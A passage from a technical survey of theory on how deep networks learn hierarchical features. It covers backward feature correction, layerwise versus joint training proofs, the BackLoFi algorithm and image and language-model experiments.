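It also compares the coefficients of these monomials instead of their values, because two polynomials can be close as functions while their highest-degree parts are far apart. For Gaussian inputs, Allen-Zhu and Li give the example

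$$P(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\,(x_i^2-1).$$

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, $P$ has a typical size of only 0.014. Its degree-two part alone is about $\epsilon\sqrt d=1$, because the constant $-1$ no longer cancels the average of $x_i^2$. A proof that compared values rather than coefficients would lose a factor of this kind repeatedly and could need $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples. The squared coefficients of the degree-two part sum to only $\epsilon^2$. For any polynomial of degree $q$ in standard Gaussian inputs, the squared coefficients of the degree-$q$ terms sum to at most $q!$ times the average square of the polynomial. This factor is 40,320 for degree eight, but it does not grow with $d$.

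### Symmetrisation and skip connections

The next step is to recover the weights from the coefficients. When a layer has several features, the top-degree terms alone do not determine the weights, because different products of weights can give the same monomial. Increasing one of these products by $10^{10}$ and reducing another by the same amount can leave the polynomial unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore use symmetrisation, which replaces all the entries for the same four features (six entries if the features are all different) with their average. The proof shows only that the student's and teacher's averages are close, but this implies that their top-degree contributions are close as functions, so the proof can subtract them and move on to lower degrees.

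Skip connections supply the missing information. In layer 4, for example, the features from layer 3 have degree eight and those from a skip connection to layer 1 have degree two, so their products have degree ten. The two factors come from different layers and are not interchangeable, so the coefficients of these products need no averaging. These coefficients, together with the top-degree terms and the imitation penalties, determine the small weights $K_{\ell+1}$ up to a rotation, which gives accurate features for the next layer.

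### Why the theorem is about the training path

Allen-Zhu and Li stress that Theorem 2 does not apply to every network with low error. The network's output depends on the deepest layer's large weights $W_L$ but not on its small weights $K_L$. In a simple counterexample, $K_L=0$ and all the other weights are perfect, so the prediction error is zero, but the deepest layer's features $S_L$ are zero on every input.

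The imitation penalties exclude this network, so the key lemma requires the whole objective to be small, not only the prediction error. It also requires the average squared size of each layer's features to stay below a limit $\tau_\ell$. A small objective does not imply this bound, so the proof must derive it from how training reached the current weights.

It does so with a self-improving bound. Whenever the average squared size of the features in layer $\ell$ is below the loose limit $\tau_\ell$ and the objective is small enough, the lemma shows that it is also below a much tighter limit $2B_\ell$, where $B_\ell$ bounds the teacher's features. Suppose the limits are 100 and 10, and one gradient step changes the average squared size by at most 1. After a step it is at most 11, which is still below 100, so the lemma applies again and brings the bound back to 10. The size could exceed 100 only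 by jumping there from below 10 in a single step. Proofs for the kernel regime use the same kind of argument to show that the weights stay near their starting point.

This is why the guarantee requires small steps and layers that are added to training gradually. If an algorithm found a network with low prediction error in some other way, the guarantee would not cover that network's features.

### What fails without the information gap

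The induction can reduce $\varepsilon$ only because $\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_\ell$ is small. If the ratio were 1, errors in layer $\ell$ would pass into layer $\ell+1$'s contribution at full size. Similarly, in the one-feature calculation with $h$ uniform between 0 and 1, the refits converge only for $\alpha<2/3$. At $\alpha=1$ they give 1.75, $-0.55$, 1.53, 0.00 and 1.75 again, and never settle.

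Training can still succeed when the argument fails. In the one-feature model with $\alpha=1$, small gradient steps on $c$ would still bring it from 1.75 to the correct value 1, because they do not overshoot as full refits do. But in larger problems, if the deeper layer's signal is as strong as the lower layer's, the lower layer may first learn features far from the right ones, and a small correction is then not enough.

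Allen-Zhu and Li tested the assumption in the 2019 paper with an ordinary residual network and SGD with momentum. The inputs were 30 random signs. The base signal $F$ had 15 outputs, the products $x_1x_2,\,x_3x_4,\dots,x_{29}x_{30}$. The composite signal $G(F)$ was the product of the first four of these, with alternating sign across the outputs. The target was

$$H(x)=\beta F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x)),$$

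with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.3 and $\beta$ varied between 0 and 1. The network learned both signals when $\beta$ was larger than $\alpha$. When $\beta$ was about as small as $\alpha$ or smaller, learning the composite signal became practically impossible.

The composite signal is a parity of eight input signs, so without the base signal the network would have to find the right set of eight coordinates among 5.9 million. With a strong base signal, it can learn the pairs first and then only has to combine four of them.

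The experiment shows, in nearly standard training, that the base signal has to be strong enough. It is weaker evidence about backward correction itself. Products of different sets of random signs are uncorrelated, so the composite signal does not distort the best fit by pairwise products the way the degree-eight terms distort layer 2 in the toy example. Reducing $\beta$ also makes the base signal harder to detect in absolute terms, whatever the size of $\alpha$. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the gap is necessary, but their theorems prove only that a large enough gap is sufficient.

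## Later proofs for deep networks, with and without backward correction

In Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, the deeper layers have to correct the earlier ones, but not every hierarchical target needs this. Two proofs from 2026 cover deep networks that train strictly one layer at a time. A third work, also from 2026, describes a target on which layerwise training fails, for a different reason than Allen-Zhu and Li gave.

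### Random hierarchy models

Ren and colleagues study a random hierarchy model, a grammar that Cagnetta, Petrini and others introduced in 2024 to examine how deep networks learn data with nested parts. Each example starts from its label, which is a single symbol. At each of $L$ levels, every symbol turns into a string of $s$ new symbols, following one of its $m$ rules at random. The $s^L$ symbols at the last level are the input. The rules are the same for all examples, and no two symbols can produce the same string, so the input determines the label. The learner sees only inputs and labels, not the symbols in between.

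From experiments and heuristic arguments, Cagnetta and the others conjectured that a deep network needs about $m^L$ examples and a shallow one about $m^{s^L}$. For $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=3$ these are

$$4^3=64\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4^{2^3}=4^8=65{,}536.$$

If every level has four symbols, there are 65,536 different inputs, so a shallow network would need about that many examples. With five levels, the two numbers are 1,024 and about $2\times10^{19}$.

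Ren and colleagues proved the upper bound for deep networks, but the lower bound for shallow networks is still a conjecture. Their full sample count also contains the factor $V^2m^2sL$, where $V$ is the number of symbols per level. In the small example this factor is 1,536, which increases the count from 64 to 98,304 examples, more than the number of inputs. The guarantee becomes informative only for deeper grammars. At five levels the same calculation gives 2.6 million examples, a tiny fraction of the $10^{19}$ inputs.

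### How each layer finds the hidden symbols

The network has one layer per level of the grammar. Each layer groups $s$ neighbouring symbols into a patch, turns the patch into a vector $x$ of fixed random features, and multiplies it by a trainable matrix $W$. Training starts with the layer next to the input. The algorithm ignores all the layers above and predicts the label directly from the first patch, by minimising

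$$\frac12\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\,\|e_{\text{label}}-Wx\|^2+\frac\lambda2\|W\|_F^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the training examples and $e_{\text{label}}$ has a 1 in the position of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. This is least squares with weight decay, so it is a convex problem.

After a simple rescaling, the layer's output for a patch is close to $q$, the list of each label's probability given that patch. Two patches from the same hidden symbol have the same $q$, because the label influences a patch only through that symbol. The layer therefore gives them nearly the same output, and so recovers the hidden symbol up to renaming.

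The layer can separate patches from different symbols only if their probabilities $q$ differ. For randomly drawn rules, the difference at level $l$, counting from the label, is about $m^{-l/2}$. An average over $n$ examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes about $m^l$ examples to detect the difference. With $m=4$ and $l=3$ the difference is about $1/8$, which gives the 64 examples above. The layer next to the input needs the most examples, and the number needed shrinks geometrically for higher layers, so the total is of order $m^L$.

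Each layer's output is only approximately right, and in a deep network such errors could build up. The random features prevent this. For two patches with representations $h$ and $h'$, the inner product of their features is close to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr),$$

where the designer chooses the width $\sigma$. Two versions of the same patch that differ by $0.1\sigma$ have an inner product of 0.995, while two different patches at a distance of $4\sigma$ have one of 0.0003. The next layer thus treats the first pair as almost identical and the second as unrelated. Small errors disappear on the way up, and no layer has to go back and correct them. In the proof, the accuracy that one layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the layer above it.

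### When layerwise training is enough

Ren and colleagues draw from this proof the informal principle that layerwise training should work if the target meets three conditions. First, the output must be correlated with the lower-level parts of the target, so that a lower layer can start learning before the upper layers do. Second, the signal must be clean, meaning that a lower layer does not fit the higher-level part of the target with terms of its own. Third, the lower-level features must be identifiable, so that a layer that fits its part of the target also learns features the next layer can use.

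They say Allen-Zhu and Li's setting meets the conditions on correlation and identifiability but lacks the clean signal. In the toy example, a frozen layer 2 would keep the error it made while training alone. No such error arises in the grammar because, once the patch is known, the remaining variation in its representation is independent of the label, so the layer has nothing else to fit.

Ren and colleagues do not present the principle as a theorem, and they consider the conditions sufficient but not necessary. The learner also affects whether the signal is clean, since a designer can restrict each layer so that it is too weak to fit the wrong terms. Ren and colleagues apply the principle to a second problem, deep quadratic functions of bits, where orthogonality keeps the signal clean. They leave open how to include backward correction when the signal is not clean.

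The training uses ordinary squared loss and weight decay, but much of the rest is unusual. The network's connections match the grammar's tree, which requires knowing $s$. The random features stay fixed, each layer learns from the first patch alone, and each layer gets a new set of examples. While each layer trains, the algorithm connects it directly to the label.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

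Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, obtains a clean signal more directly, by supplying extra labels. Every example comes with the correct answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions. Each answer is the sign of a bounded-degree polynomial, either in the input or in answers lower in the hierarchy. For a photograph, the low labels might be "curved line" and "dark region", and the next ones "leaf" and "rectangle". The algorithm uses the correct value of every label on every training example, but not the order of the labels.

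The output of a deep circuit that computes a cryptographic function is probably infeasible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. If the extra labels give the value of every gate, the problem becomes a series of shallow ones, because each gate is a simple function of the gates below it. For any circuit of polynomial size, Daniely can therefore construct a learnable hierarchy that has the circuit's output as one of its labels. The depth can be polynomial in the size of the input, compared with less than $\log\log d$ in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem. According to Daniely, earlier proofs covered only targets that a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute.

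The network is a residual network made of blocks

$$h\;\mapsto\;h+W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b).$$

The weights $W_1$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. $W_2$ starts at zero, so an untrained block passes its input on unchanged. The algorithm trains the matrices $W_2$ one block at a time, with weight decay. While it trains a block, the output is linear in that block's $W_2$ and the problem is convex.

The first block learns to predict the lowest labels with the right sign. The next level's labels are simple functions of the signs $\pm1$, but not necessarily of outputs such as 0.3 or 0.5, so the following blocks push these outputs towards $\pm1$. The proof uses the polynomial $(3z-z^3)/2$, which moves any value between 0 and 1 closer to 1. Starting from 0.5, three applications give 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. A wide block can approximate this polynomial, so training the block must reduce the loss by at least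 a comparable amount. Once the outputs are close enough to $\pm1$, the next level of labels becomes learnable.

Both layerwise proofs thus rely on later layers to remove errors in the forward pass. This works because the correct intermediate values are discrete, either symbols or signs, so small errors can be rounded away. But the intermediate features in Allen-Zhu and Li's targets are real numbers, so a later layer that receives $(x_1^2+0.1x_3^2)^2$ instead of $x_1^4$ cannot detect the error by rounding.

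The bounds are polynomial but large. In the easiest kind of hierarchy, each higher label copies one lower label. Even in this case, with the most favourable linear choice in the proof, the theorem requires more than 1,063 blocks per level for a million training examples. With 100 labels, the formula for block width gives more than $10^{16}$ neurons per block, ignoring constants and logarithms. Daniely expects the true requirements to be far smaller.

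To explain where so many labels might come from, Daniely models a human teacher as a circuit with $d$ neurons in each layer. The teacher can report majority votes over small random groups of $k$ neurons, some with reversed sign, but cannot report individual neurons. Slightly more than $k^2d\log N$ such votes per layer, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs, almost always form a learnable hierarchy. For $d=100$, $k=3$ and $N=2^{100}$, this is about 62,000 labels per layer for every example, before logarithmic factors.

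Real training examples usually carry only one label. Daniely calls the assumption of complete labels extremely strong, and notes that nobody has proved that gradient-based training of a network succeeds with one positive label per example. Unlike standard training, the method also keeps the output layer fixed and uses a loss that is infinite if a prediction has the wrong sign or an absolute value above 1. Daniely expects joint training to do better than layerwise training in practice, partly because upper layers can start to use a feature as soon as it is good enough.

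### A matrix that connects two layers

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, study what joint training adds. They start from Neural LoFi (neural low-degree filtering), a layerwise method from earlier in 2026 that replaces gradient descent with averages over the data. The method computes the averages of $y\,z$ and $y\,zz^\top$, where $z$ is the vector of features in the layer below and $y$ is the label, and keeps the directions in which these averages are largest. Random combinations of these directions, passed through the activation, become the next layer's features. The method imitates a network whose upper layers are still untrained, so that the label reaches a given neuron with the same strength on every example.

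When the upper layers have learned something, this strength varies from example to example. Consider a neuron in a middle layer. Let $z$ be the features in the layer below it, and let $g$ contain the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the inputs of the neurons in the layer above it. The cross-layer matrix is

$$A=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\,[\,y\,g\,z^\top].$$

An entry of $A$ is large if a lower feature helps predict the label when we also take into account how strongly the output responds to a particular upper neuron.

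Let $w$ be the middle neuron's incoming weights and $\omega$ its outgoing weights. When all weights are small, gradient flow on both is approximately

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=c\,A^\top\omega,\qquad\frac{d\omega}{dt}=c\,A\,w,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the activation and the width. Each set of weights makes the other grow. Now take a pair of singular vectors, with $Av=su$ and $A^\top u=sv$, and write $a=w\cdot v$ and $b=\omega\cdot u$. Then

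$$\frac{da}{dt}=cs\,b,\qquad\frac{db}{dt}=cs\,a,$$

so $a+b$ grows like $e^{cst}$ and $a-b$ shrinks like $e^{-cst}$. If $a$ starts at 0.01 and $b$ at zero, they reach 0.1007 and 0.1002 at time $3/(cs)$. The neuron has become sensitive to the lower feature $v\cdot z$ and passes it on to the upper neurons in direction $u$ with almost equal strength.

The pair with the largest $s$ grows fastest. This pair has the largest average of $y\,\psi\,\chi$ among all lower features $\chi=v\cdot z$ and upper responses $\psi=u\cdot g$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. Neither the feature nor the response has to predict the label alone. Dandi and colleagues give the example of a lower feature for fur texture, which could pair with an upper response to eyes or ears if the combination is informative about the label.

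The theorem for this growth applies only when a single neuron's weights are trained and all others are frozen. The initial weights must be tiny, and much smaller in each higher layer than in the one below. The activation must be smooth, which rules out the ReLU. The result covers only the early period, while the network's output is still close to zero. For a linear network with two weight matrices, the same equations hold throughout training if the remaining error replaces the label in $A$. The strength $m=ab$ of a balanced pair then follows $dm/dt=2m(s-m)$ in suitable units, so it grows exponentially at first and levels off at $s$. When more than two layers grow together, even the early growth is not exponential.

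To use the idea in a whole network, Dandi and colleagues designed an algorithm called BackLoFi. It builds the network with Neural LoFi, then works from the top layer down, computing $A$ between each pair of layers and adding the leading lower features $v$ to the layer in between. It sets the outgoing weights from new averages over the data and finally refits the output weights. Apart from this last fit, a linear regression, the algorithm does not minimise a loss, so it models joint training without performing it. Dandi and colleagues also prove that a continuous variant with three layers follows a closed set of equations in the limit of small steps and infinite width, but these equations describe their algorithm rather than ordinary gradient descent.

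### The deep staircase

A target that Dandi and colleagues call the deep staircase shows what the backward step can do. The input $x$ has $d$ Gaussian coordinates. The first level consists of three groups of quadratic functions of $x$, written $h_U$, $h_V$ and $h_W$, with about $d^\epsilon$ functions in each group for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The second level contains two quadratic functions of $h_U$, called $Q$ and $Z$, and a sign $S=\operatorname{sign}(h_V^\top C\,h_W)$ for a fixed matrix $C$. Up to shifting and scaling, the label is

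$$y=\tanh\Bigl(\frac{Q+ZS}{\sqrt2}+b_0\Bigr).$$

The groups $h_V$ and $h_W$ matter because $S$ determines whether $Z$ is added or subtracted. The distribution of $(Q,Z)$ does not change if $Z$ becomes $-Z$, so $(Q,ZS)$ has the same distribution for $S=1$ and $S=-1$. If one treats the first-level features as independent Gaussian variables, as they approximately are for large $d$, the label is independent of $h_V$ and $h_W$. The averages that Neural LoFi uses then contain no information about these features, however many examples there are. Transforming the label does not help either, although it reduces the number of examples needed for many targets with a single hidden direction.

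The group $h_U$ is visible, and it provides a way in. Averaged over $S$, the label still depends on $Z$ through even terms such as $Z^2$, provided that $b_0$ is not zero. The forward pass can therefore learn $h_U$, then $Q$ and $Z$, and fit a predictor that contains a multiple of $Z^2$. The derivative of this term with respect to $Z$ is proportional to $Z$, so the backward signal contains $Z$ itself. Multiplying the label by $Z$ reveals the hidden groups:

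$$\mathbb{E}[y\,h_Vh_W^\top]=0,\qquad\mathbb{E}[y\,Z\,h_Vh_W^\top]\neq0.$$

A second pass over the first layer, with the label multiplied by the backward signal, can now find $h_V$ and $h_W$.

The number of examples needed depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. If the features at the lower end have $D$ dimensions, an average over $n$ examples has an error of about $\sqrt{D/n}$ in these matrices, so a signal of size $\Delta$ can be detected when $n$ is larger than about $D/\Delta^2$. $D$ is of order $d^2$ because the first-level functions are quadratic. The signals for the visible and hidden groups have size about $d^{-\epsilon/2}$, but the part of the cross-layer matrix that reveals $Z$ as the useful signal has size only $d^{-1/2}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

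| What the algorithm has to find | Examples | For $\epsilon=1/2$ | For $\epsilon=1/2$, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible group $h_U$ | $d^{2+\epsilon}$ | $d^{2.5}$ | 100,000 |
| $Q$ and $Z$, once $h_U$ is known | $d^{2\epsilon}$ | $d$ | 100 |
| Backward signal | $d^3$ | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Hidden groups, once the signal is known | $d^{2+\epsilon}$ | $d^{2.5}$ | 100,000 |

The visible part should thus appear at about $d^{2.5}$ examples and the hidden part at about $d^3$. A general kernel method would need on the order of $d^8$ examples to fit the simplest polynomial that reveals the interaction, $Z\,h_V^\top C\,h_W$, which has degree eight in the inputs.

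These sample counts are unproved predictions. The $d^3$ count relies on the assumption that the calculated signal stands out from everything else in the cross-layer matrix, which Dandi and colleagues have not proved. They also have not accounted for the algorithm using the same examples to fit the predictor and to compute the matrix.

They tested the staircase with $d=100$, groups of 6, 5 and 5 functions, and between 1,000 and 10 million examples. Neural LoFi and BackLoFi both found the visible group, but only BackLoFi found the hidden ones. Gradient descent showed the same contrast on a network with two trainable ReLU layers on top of fixed random features. Training both layers together with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, succeeded, while training them one after the other failed. The gradient descent comparison is the more important one because the joint run is close to standard training,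 but it used only two random seeds.

### Photographs of animals and vehicles

Dandi and colleagues also ran BackLoFi on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. Always guessing "animal" would be wrong on 40% of the test images. A three-layer fully connected network trained on all 50,000 training images had a test error of 13.9% with random features, 12.3% with forward Neural LoFi, 11.1% with BackLoFi and 9.5% with gradient descent on all layers. For a convolutional network, the test error was 8.4% with random features, 7.8% with forward Neural LoFi and 6.7% with BackLoFi.

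The gain was largest with few training images. On the convolutional network, BackLoFi with 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of forward Neural LoFi with 50,000. With 500 images, BackLoFi was two points better than gradient descent.

The comparison with gradient descent favours BackLoFi somewhat. Gradient descent used the full training set at every step, without momentum or weight decay, and on the largest training sets its error was still falling when the runs ended. Dandi and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its error on the test images, and BackLoFi had more settings to choose from.

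A control experiment suggests that information from the upper layers causes BackLoFi's improvement over forward Neural LoFi. When the backward signal contained only the layer's own activation derivatives, BackLoFi did no better than the forward method.

At a fixed width, each backward pass replaces some of the old directions with new ones. Repeating the pass reduced the error until about half of the old directions had been replaced, after which the error rose. More than 97% of each new set of lower directions lay within the space that earlier passes had already selected, so the passes did not find steadily better features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, by contrast, each round makes the same features more accurate. The image results therefore support the idea that upper layers help to choose lower features, but they are not evidence for such repeated correction.

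### Correcting a feature and discovering one

Allen-Zhu and Li's correction reduces the error in features that are already roughly right. In the deep staircase, layerwise training learns nothing about $h_V$ and $h_W$, so there are no rough features to correct, and the upper layers instead make a new feature detectable. The two settings fail different conditions for layerwise training. Allen-Zhu and Li's targets lack a clean signal, and some of the staircase's lower-level parts are uncorrelated with the output.

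The two effects also reach the lower layer by different routes. Most of Allen-Zhu and Li's correction comes through the change in the remaining error, which does not help in the staircase. If $\hat f$ is the predictor learned from $Q$ and $Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\hat f)\,h_Vh_W^\top\bigr]=0,$$

because $\hat f$ depends only on $h_U$. Subtracting what the upper layers have learned leaves the hidden groups as invisible as before. Only the derivative of the output, which reaches the first layer through the upper weights, contains the factor $Z$ that reveals them. Blocking the gradient through the upper weights should therefore leave most of Allen-Zhu and Li's correction in place but prevent the discovery of $h_V$ and $h_W$.

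A single target could need both effects, and no theorem covers such a case yet. Dandi and colleagues list finite-sample guarantees for BackLoFi among the open problems. They also point to a 2026 result by Joan Bruna, which proves that one-pass SGD, training all layers at the same speed, recovers a target with structure at several scales. The proof does not use layerwise stages, but it replaces the squared loss with one that rewards correlation with the labels.

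## How far ordinary training matches the proofs

Each theorem in the table departs from standard training in at least one way. The last column shows which part of the result is open or false if the main departure is removed.

| Theorem | Data and target | Gradient taken on | Penalties and constraints | Stages | Open or false without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, one neuron | One new example per step | Weight vector of length one | None | Lower bounds fail for some targets if examples repeat |
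| Ge and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, orthogonal teacher neurons | New batches | Purpose-built loss $G$ | None | The squared loss has bad minima |
| Damian and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, polynomial in a few directions | One large batch for the first layer | Strong weight decay | First layer, then output layer | Joint training |
| Wei and colleagues | Finite training set, smooth activation | Full training set, infinite width | Weight decay, random replacement of neurons | None | Polynomial-time convergence |
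| Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | Targets with a few hidden directions | Full training set | Weight decay, constant noise | None | Convergence to the global minimum |
| Zhou and Ge | Gaussian inputs, ReLU teacher in few dimensions | Whole distribution | Shrinking weight decay | Three | Joint training in the middle stage |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Layered quadratic targets with large gaps | Single examples from a fixed set | Weight decay, imitation penalties | Adds one layer at a time | Accurate features with one set of weights per layer |
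| Ren and colleagues | Random grammar | New examples for each layer | Weight decay | One layer at a time | Joint training |
| Daniely | Labels for every intermediate step | Fixed training set | Weight decay, restricted loss | One block at a time | Learning from one label per example |

Five of the nine methods train in stages, as does Cornacchia and Massoulié's method. Theorists mostly use stages for convenience, but backward feature correction implies that a layer frozen early keeps its errors.

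Standard joint training sometimes matches the protocol used in a proof. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves a result for three-layer networks trained one layer at a time on a synthetic hierarchical target. In experiments with both the theorem's protocol and joint training, the learned features changed sharply at around $d^{1.5}$ examples, or 1,000 for $d=100$. Results on photographs differ.

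### Freezing the lower layers of an image classifier

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for backward correction in WideResNet-34-5, a residual network with 31 convolutional layers. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. First they trained only the lowest $\ell$ layers, with all deeper blocks switched off. Then they froze these layers, or all but the last two, four, six or eight of them, and trained the rest of the network. For comparison, they also trained all layers together. The other settings were ordinary: SGD with momentum, batches of 125 images, weight decay and 120 passes through the data.

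For $\ell=13$, the first 13 layers reached 72.0% test accuracy on their own. Adding 18 layers on top raised this to only 72.1% when all 13 were frozen, and to 78.3% when the last eight of the 13 could adapt. Joint training reached 79.4%.

These three numbers alone do not show that the lower features improved, because unfreezing eight layers also leaves more layers to train in the final phase. The rows below, from the full results, hold that number fixed. In each row, the final phase freezes five layers and trains the other 26, while the number of layers trained together beforehand varies.

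| Layers that trained together first | Accuracy with the first five then frozen |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 74.5% |
| 9 | 76.2% |
| 11 | 77.1% |
| 13 | 78.3% |

The five layers cannot adapt in the final phase, so most of the 5.6-point gain probably comes from better features. Some of it could come from better starting weights in the layers just above, since Allen-Zhu and Li do not say whether those layers restarted from random weights.

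The first layer hardly needed correction. When it was trained alone and then frozen, the network reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for joint training. However, Allen-Zhu and Li saw the first layer improve in AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. Its features stopped changing during 80 passes of training alone, then became clearer once the other layers were trained too. They judged this from pictures of the features, so it is not evidence of higher accuracy.

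### How far the weights move

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the size of the corrections by computing the cosine between each neuron's weight vector before and after correction. The average was between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on $\ell$. The cosine between the trained weights and the random initial weights averaged only 0.03 to 0.13. They concluded that backward correction makes small, local changes and the network is far from the kernel regime.

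The conclusion about local changes needs qualifying. The joint run started from random weights, but a penalty kept the lower layers close to the weights they had reached when trained alone, which accounts for part of the high cosine. The run does show that a network with full accuracy exists near the uncorrected weights, because the penalty did not reduce accuracy. Even so, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and rotating a unit vector by that angle moves it by 0.32.

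The low cosine between the trained weights and the random initial weights rules out the kernel regime, but it is little evidence of what the neurons learned, because weight decay alone would produce it. With the step size, momentum and decay used here, each step shrinks what remains of the initial weights by about 0.05%. The first 80 passes contain 32,000 steps, which shrink it by a factor of about $e^{16}$, or nine million.

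### Layerwise training on VGG and ResNet

Allen-Zhu and Li also compared layerwise and joint training on several VGG and ResNet classifiers. In each phase of layerwise training, they froze everything below the new layer, attached a temporary linear classifier to the new layer, and trained both for 120 passes over the data. For the ResNets, they added a block of two layers at a time.

The comparison run used nearly the same phases but left the lower layers trainable. Its accuracy was almost identical to that of joint training from a random start, so adding layers gradually does no harm by itself. This supports the proof's use of gradual unlocking. The architecture and the weight decay in each phase were also chosen to suit layerwise training.

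Layerwise training was still worse from the second layer on, and in moderately wide networks it stopped improving after about the third layer. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier work that trained each layer beneath a small auxiliary network instead of a linear classifier. In that work, accuracy rose as the gradient reached further back.

### Do the experiments isolate the mechanism?

Lower layers in these classifiers clearly benefit from training with higher ones, but the accuracies do not show why. The reason may be the over-fitting in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. A layer trained under a linear classifier might also discard information that the classifier can't use but later layers need. Or the upper layers might make a new feature detectable, as in the deep staircase. Under all three explanations, freezing a layer too early would lower accuracy.

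To distinguish them, an experiment would have to separate the change in the output error from the gradient that passes through the upper layers. Allen-Zhu and Li cite ResNet experiments with a blocked gradient, which suggest that the gradient through the upper weights matters little. Dandi and colleagues' control experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that information from the upper layers does matter, although it used their own algorithm instead of SGD.

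The most direct evidence for over-fitting in the lower layers comes from images that Allen-Zhu and Li generated to strongly activate individual neurons. They used networks trained on deliberately perturbed photographs, because the same method produces images that look like noise when applied to normally trained networks. They interpreted the images as showing that lower layers trained alone had picked up complex patterns that belong in higher layers, and that joint training removed those patterns. This matches the theory, but the evidence depends on judging pictures from specially trained networks.

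The information gap has only loose support in these data. If $\alpha_\ell$ is roughly the accuracy that layer $\ell$ adds, CIFAR-10 looks favourable. A network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of its images correctly, and going from depth seven to depth eight adds less than one percentage point. The CIFAR-100 results are less regular:

| Layers trained | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
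|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 41.1% | 58.5% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Gain in points | | 25.1 | 17.4 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The gains shrink overall, but the last one is larger than the one before it, and most ratios between neighbouring gains are between 0.2 and 0.7. The general theorem can require ratios as small as $2\times10^{-8}$. If backward correction happens in these networks, it happens far outside the conditions of the proof.

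### Canon layers in language models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, uses backward feature correction to explain a result about transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector $h_t$ for each token. Its attention layers move information between tokens at any distance. A Canon layer adds a short-range connection to the three preceding tokens:

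$$h_t'=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i}.$$

The four vectors $w_i$ are trainable, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry.

One test task measures how many steps of reasoning a model can do internally. The model reads a list of links, each from one item to the next, and must name the item $k$ links after a given one without writing down the items in between. In a version with chains of up to eight links, a standard transformer had almost zero accuracy at $k=4$. With Canon layers, which increased the parameter count by about 0.5%, accuracy exceeded 50% at $k=8$. In a harder version with up to 16 links, the standard model failed completely, while the model with Canon layers reached high accuracy at $k=16$.

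A Canon layer lets one attention layer perform a lookup that would otherwise take two. Allen-Zhu argues that this saves at most one layer, which cannot explain a gain of two to four times in reasoning depth, and therefore attributes the gain to faster learning. Models learn short chains first and build longer ones on top of them. Following $k$ links requires the lower layers to supply, at earlier tokens, features that were useless for $k-1$ links. Canon layers shorten the training signal's path back to those tokens at every layer.

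Two observations support this account over the simpler idea that Canon layers only join the tokens of multi-token words. Canon layers in the first block alone recover only a small part of the gain. In some runs, Canon layers also greatly improve accuracy for longer chains while barely changing the learning curves for $k=1$.

Neither observation is evidence specifically for backward correction, because a connection that carries the training signal backwards also carries information forwards. Mixing neighbouring tokens may simply be useful at every layer. Allen-Zhu argues this for transformers without built-in information about token positions, which have to locate nearby tokens again at each layer. Keeping the Canon connections but blocking the gradient through them would help separate the two effects.

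The closest counterpart to the CIFAR-100 study would be to freeze a model that can follow $k-1$ links and train new layers on top. Allen-Zhu presents this as a thought experiment and states that the method fails completely in practice, but supports this with general experience of layerwise training and the earlier image experiments.

The explanation also differs from the 2020 theorem, in which joint training refines features that are already roughly right. The language-model account is closer to the deep staircase, because the lower layers lack a feature that the next step needs. Allen-Zhu limits the claim to efficiency, because a standard transformer could eventually reach comparable accuracy with unlimited data and training steps.

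### A vanishing gradient is not learning

One theorem makes almost no departures from ordinary gradient descent, but its conclusion is much weaker. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers fully connected networks of any width and any depth $L\ge2$, with any training set and any initial weights. The activation must be smooth, like tanh, which excludes the ReLU. Each step uses the full training set, and training has no penalties or stages.

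The unusual part is the step size. Let $E_t$ be the training loss at step $t$ and $\|W_t\|$ the norm of all the weights together. Then

$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{\rho\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{E_t}\bigr)\bigl(1+\|W_t\|+\dots+\|W_t\|^{2L-2}\bigr)},$$

where $\rho$ depends on the network, the loss and the size of the inputs. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most of order $T^{-1/L}$.

The proof rests on how sharply the loss can curve. In a deep network the curvature has no fixed limit, but Mu and Klabjan bound it by a polynomial of degree $2L-2$ in the weight norm. The step size above is small enough that each step lowers the loss by at least $\eta_t\|\nabla E_t\|^2/(2L)$. Since the loss cannot become negative,

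$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\|\nabla E_t\|^2\le 2L\,E_0.$$

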